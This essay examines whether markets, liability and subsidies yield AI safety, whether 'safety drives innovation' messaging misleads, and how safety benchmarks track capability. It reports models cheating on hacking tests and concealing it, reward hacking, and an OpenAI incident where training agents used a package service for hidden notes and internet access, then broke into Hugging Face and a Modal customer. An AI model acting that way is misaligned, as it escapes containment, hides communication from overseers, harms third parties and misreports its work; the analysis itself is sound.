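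Cheating rates varied less between models in tests by AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute. AISI used an automated monitor to look for forbidden shortcuts in its tests of hacking skills, and treats its figures as lower bounds because the monitor misses some cases. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, and that the models then failed to mention the cheating. OpenAI's next two models cheated in 11.4% and 12.6% of runs, so there was little sign of steady improvement.

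Customers notice some reward hacking. *Your AIs don't do what you want this is really bad*, a LessWrong post, draws on more than 3,000 examples from real use, some of which cost the victims thousands of dollars. The examples can't show how common reward hacking is, and they leave out cases nobody noticed.

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used the market for second-hand cars to explain why hidden faults can drive good products out. Suppose a careful AI agent is worth $100 a month to a business and a careless one $60. If half the agents on sale are careful and buyers can't tell which, they will pay about $80 for either. A developer that spends $90 a month on providing the careful agent loses $10 on each sale, while one that spends $50 on the careless agent makes $30. The careful developer leaves the market or spends less on care, although buyers would have paid enough to cover its costs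 if they could have recognised the better agent.

Published tests are the obvious remedy. Zuckerberg supports them and has called for "a larger and more diverse ecosystem of evaluators". *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) proposes that developers report reliability alongside accuracy, so that a company could require a minimum score before letting an agent deal with customers. But the paper warns that developers could improve the scores without fixing the faults. Anthropic also notes that a model may behave differently if it recognises a test.

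Someone also has to pay for the tests. Every buyer benefits from a public ranking whether or not they help fund it, so each has a reason to leave the expense to others. Gray Swan funds its public tests itself, but it sells private ones to AI developers. It has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but buyers also have to trust that it follows the policy.

### The Hugging Face incident

Even fully informed buyers would have little reason to pay to protect strangers. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, harmed another company but not OpenAI's own customers.

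OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the incident to May, when the company was training research models that it did not plan to release. The agents were supposed to work separately and offline. They discovered that they could use Artifactory, a service they fetched software packages from, to leave notes for one another and to reach the internet. An internal team noticed signs of both in late May, but the people leading the response to a security problem in early July did not know about the notes. They rebuilt Artifactory, which happened to erase the notes, and OpenAI resumed testing the models' hacking skills.

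The test, called ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. Agents stuck on these tasks set up a new message board and began searching other companies' systems for the answers. Faisal puts the numbers at about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages. One agent took control of part of a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal. Others found Hugging Face passwords that users had accidentally left on the public internet and used them, along with flaws the company didn't know about, to break in.

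The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They gained nothing by it. Most already had the answers that OpenAI's grading program required, but they kept going because they had read that the public version of the test also checked the method.

OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or how its products worked, so customers had no direct reason to leave. They also couldn't have avoided the model mainly responsible, because it was never on sale. OpenAI had given its models weaker safeguards in these tests than in its public products, to learn what the models could do. That is a respectable reason, but the weaker safeguards left everyone else less protected than OpenAI's customers.

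OpenAI suffered from its own mistake. The agents read 956 secrets stored on its systems, and it had to delay training while it made repairs. OpenAI therefore had selfish reasons to contain its models properly, but it still failed to, partly because the people who saw the warning signs were not the ones who had to act on them. An incentive to be careful works only if the company understands the danger in time. Axios adds that Anthropic and Meta have said their models also hacked real systems in tests before release. Meta's admission came weeks before Zuckerberg argued that customers and lawsuits would keep companies in check.

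### A safeguard that is worth having but doesn't sell

Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $4 per customer. Each customer would pay $3 more for a product that has it, and it would also spare people who never bought the product a loss of $10 per customer. The benefits would total $13, so society would be $9 better off per customer, but the developer would be $1 worse off. A company that cares about profit would therefore leave the safeguard out, even if its customers were perfectly informed.

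Economists call the loss to outsiders an externality. In principle the outsiders could get together and pay the developer to add the safeguard, but they are usually scattered and don't know they are in danger. Liability is more practical. Let s be the share of outsiders' losses that the developer expects to pay in damages. The safeguard now saves it 10s as well as earning 3, so adding it is profitable when

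$$3 + 10s > 4$$

or when s is above 0.1.

| Share of the loss the developer expects to pay | Its gain from adding the safeguard |
|---|---|
| None | −1 |
| 5% | −0.5 |
| 10% | 0 |
| 50% | +4 |
| 100% | +9 |

This supports Zuckerberg's point about lawsuits, because even a fairly weak liability system can change the decision. But courts are public institutions, so an argument that depends on them doesn't show that market forces alone are enough.

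The share can easily fall below 10%. Victims have to learn that an AI harmed them, find out whose it was and prove it. Hugging Face noticed the intruders, but it was OpenAI's investigation that connected the attack to OpenAI's agents. If OpenAI had kept poorer records or said nothing, Hugging Face might have had nobody to sue. Liability can also discourage a company from looking for problems, if looking mainly produces evidence against it. When each victim loses only a little, few will sue.

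Companies can also end up paying damages only years after the harm begins. Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay billions of dollars to settle claims that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children, Kitson reported. By then both services had been running for well over a decade, and they had stayed popular through years of accusations that they harmed their users. An AI company in a race may care more about this year's lead than about a settlement in ten years.

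Very large disasters defeat liability in another way, because a company can't pay more than it has. If p is the yearly chance of a disaster, D the damage and W the company's total worth, its expected bill is at most

$$p \times \min(D, W)$$

Suppose a company worth $500 billion has an AI with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm to society is $10 billion a year, but the company's expected loss is at most $500 million, because it can't lose more than it is worth. If it spent $2 billion a year on a safeguard that removed the danger, it would lose money, even though society would gain five times what the safeguard cost. Compulsory insurance would help with smaller accidents, since insurers would charge careless companies more, but no insurer could cover $10 trillion, and a disaster that killed most people might leave no courts to hear claims.

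Customers have little reason to pay more for a model that lowers the risk of catastrophe. Each would benefit a little from the lower risk, but so would everyone else, and one customer's choice barely affects it. Even a buyer who fears such a disaster may still sensibly choose the cheaper model.

### How solar power became cheap

Solar panels also benefit people who don't buy them, and people now buy them to save money, so AE Studio's comparison with clean energy suggests that customers may come to pay for safety too. Solar panels became cheap in large part because manufacturers competed fiercely on price and buyers chose the cheapest ones, but governments also spent decades paying for the research and creating many of the customers.

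The American space programme was an early buyer of solar cells, because satellites needed power and the price hardly mattered. After the oil crisis of 1973, the US government paid for research into cells for use on the ground. Japan began to subsidise panels on private roofs in the 1990s. Germany's renewable energy law of 2000 required grid operators to buy solar power at a high fixed price for 20 years, and electricity customers covered the extra cost through their bills. Chinese manufacturers, with state support, then built very large factories to meet the demand.

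In a 2018 paper, Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik found that public and private research contributed most to making solar modules cheaper between 1980 and 2012, and that larger factories became almost as important after 2001. Policies that enlarged the market drove much of the private research and the growth in production. Even Georgetown, which AE Studio cites as a city that chose renewable power on price, did so while federal tax credits were lowering that price.

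The comparison with solar power is therefore a good argument for public spending on safety, but not for leaving safety to the market. AE Studio was open about this, since it asked for public money. But it wanted rewards without penalties, whereas Germany required grid operators to buy solar power and electricity customers to pay for it.

Safety is also harder to subsidise. A government can pay for the electricity a solar panel produces because a meter records it, but there is no similar way to count the disasters a safeguard has prevented. If a government paid developers for low scores on a test of cheating, some would train their models to pass the test rather than to stop cheating.

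A solar panel's owner can't save money by making it less clean, because the same process produces the power and avoids the smoke. Some AI safety properties, such as honesty about results, are also inseparable from the product, but a developer can leave out many other safeguards, such as monitors or barriers around models in training. Research can make these cheaper too, as Anthropic did with its classifiers. But even a cheap safeguard is an expense if it brings in no revenue, and a competitor can save a little by doing without it.

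### Which safety properties sell

Customers pay for a safety property when they benefit from it and can tell it is there. The table applies this to some of the main properties, with rough judgements in the last column.

| Property | Do buyers gain? | Can they check? | Does it sell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Yes | Usually, by using the product | Yes |
| Keeping customers' data private | Yes | Partly, through contracts and audits | Yes |
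| Resisting prompt injection | Yes | Only with expert tests | In part |
| Admitting failure instead of faking success | Yes | Rarely, without expert tests | In part |
| Refusing to help make weapons | Very little, and some lose useful answers | Partly | Poorly, and it can lose customers |
| Containing unreleased models | Very little | No | No |
| Preventing very rare catastrophes | Yes, but so does everyone else | No | No |

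The market claim is right about the top of this table, since developers would probably keep improving how well their models follow instructions even without any safety laws. But it is wrong about the bottom, where customers have almost no influence and the possible harm is greatest. Independent tests could help honest agents and attack-resistant ones sell better, and liability could give developers a reason to contain their unreleased models. Neither would do much about a disaster that caused more damage than anyone could pay for.

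The properties that sell today may not always be the ones that matter most to buyers. Most of the agents that Pan and colleagues studied stop for human input after ten steps or fewer, so someone regularly sees what they are doing. As businesses let agents work for longer between stops, reliability will matter more to them and they will see less of the work. Demand for trustworthy agents could then rise while customers become worse at recognising them.

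## When a true but selective message is dishonest

Lawmakers and voters can check even less of a developer's safety work than customers can, so they depend on what developers and advocates tell them. The charge of dishonesty is that developers and advocates make true statements about the benefits of safety that leave people with a false belief about its costs.

### Lying, implying and choosing what to mention

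On the most widely accepted definition, lying is telling someone something you believe to be false, intending them to believe it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008). In one of the encyclopedia's examples, Mary's boyfriend asks whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She truthfully answers that Valentino has had glandular fever for the past two weeks, but she went out with him the night before. Mary hasn't lied on this definition, although some philosophers would say she has.

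The philosopher Paul Grice explained how answers like Mary's work. Listeners assume that a speaker is cooperating with them. According to *Grice*, a set of University of Washington teaching notes, a cooperative speaker gives enough information, says only what she believes and has evidence for, stays relevant and is clear. When her words alone would fall short of this, listeners infer what she must have meant. John assumes that Mary's answer is relevant, and it is relevant only if the illness kept her and Valentino apart. Grice called such an unstated message a conversational implicature. Similarly, if a senator asks whether safety rules would slow AI down and a company's witness replies that safety work has made its models better, the senator will probably take that to mean "no".

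Schauer and Zeckhauser (2009), in *Paltering*, divide a lie into three parts: an intention to deceive, words that are literally false, and a listener who ends up with a false belief. Paltering has the first and third parts without the false words. In the paper's example, Zeckhauser, who plays tournament bridge, might say that he reached the finals of the World Pairs Championship without mentioning that a tenth of the pairs do.

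People can also mislead without meaning to. In *Lying, Misleading, and Negligent Falsehood*, the philosopher Jennifer Saul (2021) describes a health official who truthfully announces that confirmed COVID-19 rates are falling. He knows that tests are scarce but doesn't consider that many listeners don't know this. She calls this negligent misleading, which means making a claim that is likely to mislead without taking enough care to prevent it.

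In *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt describes people who don't care whether what they say is true. A review in Philosophy Now points out that such talk, unlike a lie, may happen to be true. A press officer who writes that safety "drives innovation" because the phrase did well with focus groups, and never asks whether it does, is bullshitting in Frankfurt's sense even if the phrase is correct.

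A person can frame an issue without doing anything wrong. In 1993, the communication scholar Robert Entman defined framing as selecting some aspects of reality and making them more prominent to promote a particular view of what the problem is, what caused it, how to judge it or what to do about it. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, 72% of people preferred a health programme that would save 200 out of 600 lives to a gamble with the same average result. Only 22% preferred the programme when it was described as one in which 400 people would die.

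Philosophers disagree about whether it is better to mislead someone with true words than with false ones. Saul (2012), in *Just go ahead and lie*, argued that it usually isn't, if everything else is equal. An older tradition, which includes Kant, holds that lying does extra damage because people can only live together if they can rely on each other's word. Barber (2019), in *Lying, Misleading, and Dishonesty*, draws on both views and defines dishonesty as expressing what one knows to be untrue, whether by stating it or by implying it. Someone who knows there are no foxes nearby and tells a neighbour "I never realised we have foxes" is therefore dishonest. Someone who scatters the neighbour's rubbish to make it look as if foxes did it is deceptive but not dishonest, because he hasn't expressed anything. On Barber's view, the witness who means the senator to hear "no", and knows that the true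 answer is "yes", is dishonest even if his words are literally true.

### How speakers and listeners judge the same palter

Speakers tend to judge themselves more leniently. For *Artful Paltering*, Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017) ran a pilot survey of 184 executives on a negotiation course about paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. In some or most of their negotiations, 52% said they paltered and 21% said they lied outright. Almost a third thought they were being honest when they paltered, while 5% thought so when they lied.

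The survey calls for some caution because Harvard investigators later concluded that Francesca Gino, one of the paper's five authors, had committed misconduct in other research, which she denies. In Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a record of who handled the paper's data, three of her four co-authors say she helped collect data only for the survey of executives, and the fourth doesn't know. The six experiments therefore probably don't depend on data she collected.

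In one experiment, 80 students each played the owner of a piece of land and negotiated face to face with a buyer who was secretly working for the researchers. The land was worth far more for commercial use than for housing, and the buyer planned to use it commercially. When the student asked about this, the buyer told the truth, lied, or said that the firm had only ever developed residential property, which was true. Each student wrote down the lowest price they would accept, then learned the buyer's real plan.

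| Buyer's answer | Sellers who expected commercial use | Average lowest price | Buyer's honesty, rated after the truth came out (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million | 6.0 |
| Palter | 8% | $46.5 million | 3.0 |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million | 2.3 |

The palter, a true but misleading statement, worked about as well as the lie and did about as much damage to the buyer's reputation. The differences could be due to chance.

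Two further experiments compared how the two sides judged the same conduct. In the first, 258 people imagined the sale of a used car that had twice failed to start. The buyer asked about engine problems, and the seller replied that the car drove smoothly and had started without trouble in freezing weather the week before. People in the seller's role rated their own honesty and trustworthiness 3.42 out of 7 on average, and people in the buyer's role rated the seller's 2.49. Part of the difference may come from the instructions. The researchers told the buyers that the seller had knowingly withheld the facts while creating the opposite impression, but told the sellers only that the buyer had left without knowing about the problems.

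The second experiment used live online negotiations between 98 pairs. Buyers told to palter rated their own honesty at 5.0, while the sellers rated it at 2.8. But sellers also gave lower ratings than buyers when the buyers had been told to answer honestly, at 4.6 against 6.1. Paltering itself therefore accounts for only about 0.7 points of the 2.2-point gap, and that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The true effect may be larger, because a fifth of the buyers told to be honest paltered anyway.

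A final experiment tested whether it matters if the listener has asked a direct question. Sellers who paltered about the engine in answer to one rated their own conduct at 2.74, compared with 3.41 for those who volunteered the same words. Rogers and colleagues write in their summary that the people deceived make this distinction, but every participant played the seller, so the result shows only how sellers judged themselves.

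These findings make it plausible that an advocate who has said only true things about AI safety will feel honest while the audience feels cheated once it learns about the costs. They don't show that this happens with any particular advocate. In the experiments, one side knew a simple fact for certain and stood to gain from hiding it in a single negotiation. But the costs of AI safety are uncertain, experts dispute them in public, and advocates usually face the same audience again.

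### The charge, premise by premise

The accusation against the enabler frame has five steps:

1. The speaker says that safety serves capabilities.
2. The audience will infer that nothing important has to be given up for safety.
3. That inference is false.
4. The speaker knows this, or should know it.
5. The message therefore misleads.

A speaker who wants the audience to draw a false inference from a true but selective message is paltering, while one who hasn't thought about that inference is negligently misleading them.

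The third premise is about the world, so it doesn't depend on which of the four claims the speaker makes. It is well supported for developers of the most advanced systems, since OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing releases, but it may not be for a particular product. For example, a small company loses nothing important if its only safeguard is a filter that adds 1% to its computing bill and rarely blocks a legitimate question.

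The fourth premise depends on who is speaking. Saul thinks a health official who repeats a false rumour at a press conference without checking it is negligent, while a bartender who repeats it to a friend perhaps isn't. By the same standard, the head of an AI company should know what the company's safeguards cost, but a town councillor who has heard that "safety drives innovation" can't reasonably be expected to. The speaker must also be able to foresee what the audience will conclude. An engineer who tells other engineers that safety training raised a test score can assume they will ask about the other tests.

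Some safety measures also improve performance, but how an audience understands this claim depends heavily on the word "some". Listeners who expect a speaker to give enough information will usually take "some" to mean "not all", because someone who could truthfully say "all" would have done so. They would therefore infer from "Some safety measures make AI better" that others don't. If the speaker instead says "Safety makes AI better", they could easily conclude that safety has no costs. The charge of dishonesty is strongest when a speaker has evidence for the first sentence but says the second.

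Even then, the second premise is a prediction about what people will believe, so critics need evidence for it. Rogers and colleagues asked the sellers what they thought the buyer would do with the land. Researchers could similarly show two groups of legislative staff a statement that safety serves capabilities, adding a sentence about costs for one group, and ask both how long they expect safety work to delay a new model. If the groups gave the same answers, the premise would be false for that audience.

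Calling safety a precondition doesn't naturally suggest that it has no costs. People usually insist that something is indispensable when it is expensive and someone might want to skip it. The charge of dishonesty therefore mostly fails against this claim, and it certainly fails against Raimondo, who openly told developers to hold some systems back. It has more force against the short version, "Safety fosters innovation", when used on its own.

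A speaker who makes the no-tradeoff claim says outright that safety doesn't reduce performance or speed, so the audience doesn't have to infer it. The claim is false of advanced AI, so the speaker's honesty depends on what they believe. Speakers who make the claim without believing it are lying. Those who believe it without having checked are negligent if their position gives them a duty to check. Those who have studied the evidence carefully and still believe it are honest but wrong.

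The charge of dishonesty doesn't fit the market claim well either. Someone who says that competition will produce enough safety is predicting that customers will pay for it, not hiding the cost. Zuckerberg even cited Meta's own delay of Muse. He openly states his conclusion that nobody needs to slow the industry down, so others can dispute it. His argument is weak when the harm falls on people other than the customers, but that doesn't make it dishonest.

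### Replies from defenders

Defenders of a selective message can rightly point out that no message mentions everything, and that a critic who lists the costs of safety leaves out most of the benefits. An omission therefore isn't dishonest in itself. It depends on whether the missing fact would change the audience's decision. A surgeon who recommends a knee operation has to mention that the patient will spend six weeks on crutches, because that could change the patient's mind. For the same reason, a legislator deciding whether to require safety tests should be told how long a delay they would cause.

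A second reply is that the phrase "alignment tax" is itself slanted. Rosenblatt objects to presenting alignment as a "mandatory 'tax' that labs must grudgingly pay", and he has a point, because the word "tax" suggests pure loss and draws attention away from the benefits. A critic who talks to lawmakers only about the alignment tax could leave them believing that safety always makes products worse, which is also false.

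But it is still dishonest to mention only the benefits of safety work to an audience that also needs to know the costs. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, "200 will live" and "400 will die" describe the same result, so anyone who hears one can work out the other. But someone who hears only that "training on human ratings made the model more helpful" can't work out that a release was three months late, because these are separate facts. Speakers who dislike the word "tax" can say "cost", or give the figure and explain what they are comparing it with.

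Defenders also argue that giving each audience the true reasons it cares about is ordinary persuasion. A campaigner for cycle lanes may talk to doctors about exercise and to shopkeepers about passing trade. This is a good defence of choosing different reasons for different people, but not of telling only some of them about the drawbacks. If the lanes will remove forty parking spaces, and the campaigner tells the doctors but not the shopkeepers, she has hidden the loss from the people most likely to object.

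Finally, a defender might say that everyone knows advocates exaggerate. Schauer and Zeckhauser accept a version of this for the dealer who calls a used car a "cream puff". Buyers know how dealers talk and aren't fooled, so it hardly counts even as mild paltering. The defence works when listeners know how much to discount. Legislators know that a lobbyist will make her client's product sound good, but they can't tell from her enthusiasm whether the safety work took two weeks or nine months. They are also less likely to discount the message at all when the speaker appears as a researcher.

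### Three questions for a speaker

These answers suggest three questions. Would the speaker state the costs if asked? Would the speaker tell every audience about the same costs and limits, even if the reasons differ? If listeners stated their conclusions, would the speaker agree?

An invented case shows why the first two are not enough. A lobbyist for an AI developer truthfully tells a committee that safety training made the company's model 12% better at programming. She gives every member a 60-page report, with a table on page 47 showing that the safety work delayed the release by four months and that the model now refuses 6% of legitimate chemistry questions. She will direct anyone who asks about costs to page 47, and she gives the same talk and the same report to everybody. But when the chair says, "So a safety law wouldn't slow you down," she doesn't correct the mistake and replies only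 that the results speak for themselves.

The lobbyist passes the first two tests and fails the third. Barber distinguishes cancelling an implication, or removing it at once, from later denying that one ever meant it. The annex only helps her deny it later. It would be a fair disclosure to specialists who read annexes, but she can see that the chair hasn't read it. She could have cancelled the implication by adding, "It also took us four months."

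AE Studio's essay does better than the lobbyist on the first question. Both versions state in the main text that not every alignment technique will have a negative tax, and that alignment may be expensive at first. These statements would correct a reader who was about to conclude that all safety work brings a net benefit.

It does worse on the second. Both versions were public, so the company wasn't keeping the warning about superintelligence secret, but it left that warning out of the version for conservatives. Without the warning, which isn't about the costs of safety, a reader could conclude that the kind of safety that improves capabilities is all the safety people need. That may be a more dangerous mistake than underestimating a delay. The omission is especially awkward because Rosenblatt advises against talking down to conservatives or "otherwise avoiding hard truths". He may have cut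 the footnotes only to shorten the piece, which would be negligent misleading at worst. It would be paltering only if he wanted readers to miss the warning.

The problem with Rosenblatt's essay is a claim it makes outright rather than one it implies. His suggested message for lawmakers includes the line "on balance, alignment is not a cost", and a lawmaker who concluded that alignment costs nothing overall would have understood him correctly. Ten favourable papers don't support that conclusion. The essay's earlier caveat doesn't cancel the claim, since a few techniques could be expensive and alignment could still cost nothing overall. AE Studio had argued much the same thing to critics for months, so it probably believed the claim. The fair criticism is that the essay overclaimed, which is a failure of care with evidence rather than a lie.

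**Huang's "false choice".** Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that the Nvidia chief said of innovation, speed and safe products that "you could definitely have both at the same time". Huang also said that companies should pause to fix unsafe products. He does reasonably well on the first two questions because he volunteered this downside on the same occasion and to the same audience.

The third is harder because "false choice" has two meanings. It may mean that a company doesn't have to give up all its speed to be safe, which is true, but hardly anyone disputes it. Or it may mean that a company never has to give up any speed, which Huang's own exception contradicts. The real disagreement is about how much speed to give up for how much safety, and the phrase hides that question. Huang should have known that the stronger meaning was false, since OpenAI had publicly paused some of its training only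 the month before. People could work out that he meant something weaker if they heard all his remarks, but not if they saw only the slogan. His company sells chips to the developers he was urging to run fast, which is a reason to check what he says but not evidence that he doesn't believe it.

Amodei volunteers a cost of Anthropic's strategy, which is to lead by example. He writes that this works better from the front, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He adds that the company has made many mistakes and that faster progress has made the central tradeoffs more acute. He also mentions sacrificing revenue, which is flattering, but his admission that Anthropic speeds up a technology he considers dangerous is not. He would agree with a reader who concluded that safety involves real tradeoffs.

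Anthropic as a whole has a less consistent record on the second question, because it called the overhead of its first classifiers minimal until it had classifiers with lower overhead to present. The figures were public, so only the emphasis changed, but the question is meant to identify such changes.

Candour can also persuade people of claims it doesn't support. A reader impressed by Amodei's admission may be more willing to accept his next judgement, that the company's record validates its strategy. The admission shows that he has considered the tension, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic has resolved it well, and he has an obvious interest in believing that it has.

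### Honest messages that do harm

A speaker can pass all three tests and still leave the public worse informed, because other people decide what to repeat. Saul calls this third-party misuse. In 2006 the political scientist Walter Mebane wrote that a test based on Benford's law, which describes how often each digit appears in certain sets of numbers, was worth taking seriously as a way to detect election fraud. After the 2020 US election, conspiracy theorists combined his remark with accurate vote totals to argue that Joe Biden had cheated. They used a version of the test that looks at first digits, which doesn't work on vote totals from small precincts. Mebane had said nothing false or careless, but he quickly published a paper explaining the error. Saul thinks experts sometimes have a duty to correct this kind of misuse.

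The claim that safety serves capabilities is easy to misuse because it is short and people want to hear it. Suppose a researcher reports that a safety method raised a model's scores on two tests and lowered them on three. A company quotes only the first half of the sentence, and a senator who reads the quotation says that safety doesn't hurt performance. The researcher was honest, but she could have made the misuse harder by putting the gains and losses in the same clause, and she can still correct the senator.

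Harm can also occur when nobody believes anything false. Suppose a company has five safety researchers working on reliability and five on containing models during training. An adviser truthfully tells the board that reliability work brings in customers and containment doesn't. The board moves four people from containment to reliability. Everyone understood the facts, but the company is now more likely to let a dangerous model escape. The fault lies in what the board cares about. If the adviser foresaw this decision, she might have had good reason to say more, but she hasn't deceived anyone.

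Conversely, a misleading message can do some good. An advocate might get a useful safety law passed by letting legislators think it will cost nothing. Schauer and Zeckhauser explain how this would harm honest speakers. Suppose that 5 of every 100 messages are palters. A listener who believes everything makes 5 mistakes. A suspicious listener who rejects anything doubtful avoids those 5, but in their example also rejects a tenth of the 95 honest messages, which makes 9.5 mistakes. If the number of palters rises to 10, the trusting listener makes 10 mistakes and the suspicious one makes 9. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, it now makes sense to be suspicious, and a tenth of honest speakers are disbelieved.

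This is partly why Schauer and Zeckhauser (2007), in *Paltering*, an earlier version of their chapter, wanted harmful paltering to be penalized at least as severely as lying. Legislators who discover that a safety law promoted as having no downside delayed products by months may not believe the next person who tells them that a safeguard adds little overhead, even if that person means something like Anthropic's newer classifiers and has the measurements to prove it.

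## When capability work is presented as safety work

Legislators who hear from a company that safety pays for itself also need to know what the company counts as safety. If it trains a larger model that makes fewer factual mistakes, it can call the result a better product, a safer one or both. Critics who think companies and researchers abuse this freedom call the abuse "safetywashing", a term they use for two different practices.

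One meaning of "safetywashing" is public relations that overstates how much a company cares about safety. People in online discussions of AI risk were using the word this way by 2022, by analogy with greenwashing. The classic example of greenwashing is a hotel that asks guests to reuse their towels for the planet's sake and saves money on laundry. An AI company might set up a safety team and promote it in interviews, but give it no power to stop a release. Or it might respond to public worry about dangerous chatbots by talking about how polite its chatbots are.

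One participant in those discussions objected to the word "safetywashing". Anyone can measure a company's carbon emissions, the participant argued, but nobody knows the correct way to make advanced AI safe, so people might use the word to attack researchers whose priorities they don't share. Someone who thinks human extinction is unlikely and works on reducing bias in medical software is still making AI safer. The participants suggested naming the danger, for example by saying "existential safety" for work on threats to humanity's survival. Being specific would also help with the enabler frame, because people can check whether stronger containment improves performance much more easily than whether "safety" does.

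The other practice occurs in research, and it can happen without anyone being insincere. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the title word to mean presenting capability improvements as safety advances. They blame public relations for some of it, but they also think that people treat almost anything from a famous safety team as safety research, and that researchers describe ordinary capability work as safety work to win grants.

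### How closely safety tests follow capability

Ren and colleagues, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, wanted to know which safety benchmarks measure something other than general ability. A benchmark is a standard test on which researchers compare models. They took 27 base models and 26 chat models and collected their scores on a dozen ordinary capability benchmarks, including school mathematics, medical exam questions and common-sense reasoning. They then analysed the two groups separately, in four steps:

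1. They rescaled the scores so that every benchmark had the same average and the same spread.
2. They used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted sum of the benchmarks on which the models differ most. This single sum captured about 71% of the variation among chat models and 78% among base models.
3. They used the sum as each model's capability score. Mixtral 8x22B, a large chat model, scored 4.85, and a very small Qwen model scored −7.56.
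4. They ranked the models by capability score, ranked them again on each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A higher safety score always meant a safer model.

The measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation. If n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks, then, when no models tie,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

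Suppose the safety benchmark ranks five models in the same order as the capability score, except that the two weakest are swapped. Those two models' ranks each differ by 1, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9, or 90%. If the safety benchmark reverses the whole order, ρ is −100%.

For comparison, the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%. The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. Ren and colleagues called anything below 40% low. These are some of their results for chat models:

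| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | The model understands long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | It recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It doesn't repeat popular falsehoods | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives the kind of answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats different groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
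| Human-written jailbreaks | It resists tricks that people have shared online | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | It avoids harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

"Safetywashing", a 2024 paper, found that about half of the safety benchmarks it examined correlated highly with general capability. A developer can raise its scores on those benchmarks by training a larger model, then announce progress on safety. On some other benchmarks, more capable models did worse. They were more likely to repeat users' opinions and answered more questions about weapons correctly, so more capable AI is not always safer.

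QuALITY is in the table because researchers have used it to study scalable oversight, the problem of supervising an AI that knows more than its supervisors. They have used GPQA, the graduate-level science test, for the same purpose, and its scores correlated with capability at 77.7%. But Xie and colleagues used GPQA to measure how much reasoning ability their models lost through safety training. The same drop in GPQA score could therefore count as a loss of capability in one paper and a loss of safety in another.

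Sometimes the choice of formula decides what a benchmark measures. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it gets 70% of questions right when it claims to be 70% sure. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, which is better when it is lower. If c is the model's stated confidence and a is the share of answers it gets right at that confidence, the score is the average of

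$$(a - c)^2 + a(1-a)$$

The Brier score is the sum of two terms. The first is the calibration error, and the other shrinks as a model gets nearly everything right. Suppose a weak model always gives 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time, while a strong one always gives 90% and is right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the weak model's Brier score is 0.24 and the strong one's is 0.09. Someone who compared only these scores would wrongly conclude that the strong model is better calibrated, when it is only more accurate. Across chat models, Brier scores correlated with accuracy at 95.5%, while a measure of the calibration error alone correlated with accuracy at 20.1%.

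Ren and colleagues also give an example from industry. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes ambiguous questions, where the right answer is that nobody can tell, and others whose answer is in the text. The second kind was meant as a comparison, and scores on it correlate with capability at 76.8%. Google DeepMind nevertheless reported those scores as a safety measure.

### Whether the correlations could have another cause

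Newer models tend to be more capable, and developers have usually given them more safety training too, so capability and safety scores could rise together even if a safety benchmark didn't measure capability at all. A reader raised this objection to *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), the paper's summary on LessWrong. They added that if developers start removing knowledge of weapons from their best models, WMDP's negative correlation with capability could turn positive without any change to the test. Researchers could also get the correlation they want by choosing which models to include.

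adamk, one of the authors, agreed that the correlations don't show a causal connection and may not hold for later models. He or she defended them as a practical first step towards finding out which dangers will persist as models grow. They should be recalculated as training methods change, adamk thought, preferably among models from the same family or with similar training.

More safety training in newer chat models can't fully explain why TruthfulQA and MT-Bench scores correlate with capability. The correlations were still 69.7% and 64.2% among base models, which developers don't train to behave as safe assistants.

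A correlation between models doesn't show what happens when a developer changes one model. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, Qwen's TruthfulQA score rose while its mathematics score fell. A benchmark can therefore correlate with capability across many models and still detect a safety improvement unrelated to capability. Ren and colleagues know that researchers can compare versions of a single model, but they think this practice breaks down once a benchmark becomes popular and companies want to raise their scores. Their findings are strong evidence against a company that cites a higher score to claim its new, larger model is safer than the old one, but weaker evidence against a researcher who shows that a technique raised the same model's score.

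A high correlation may also mean that a benchmark fails to measure the danger. A model with a perfect TruthfulQA score might still lie about what it has done. adamk and colleagues accept that some benchmarks may not measure the property they are named after. The table therefore doesn't show that scaling models will be enough to make them honest.

The figures describe models from 2024 or earlier, and the authors expected them to change, but the objection about safety training still applies to newer tests. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheated least in Gray Swan's 2026 tests, but both companies build very capable models and do a lot of alignment work, so the ranking can't show which of these led to less cheating.

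### How a subsidy for safety can pay for capability

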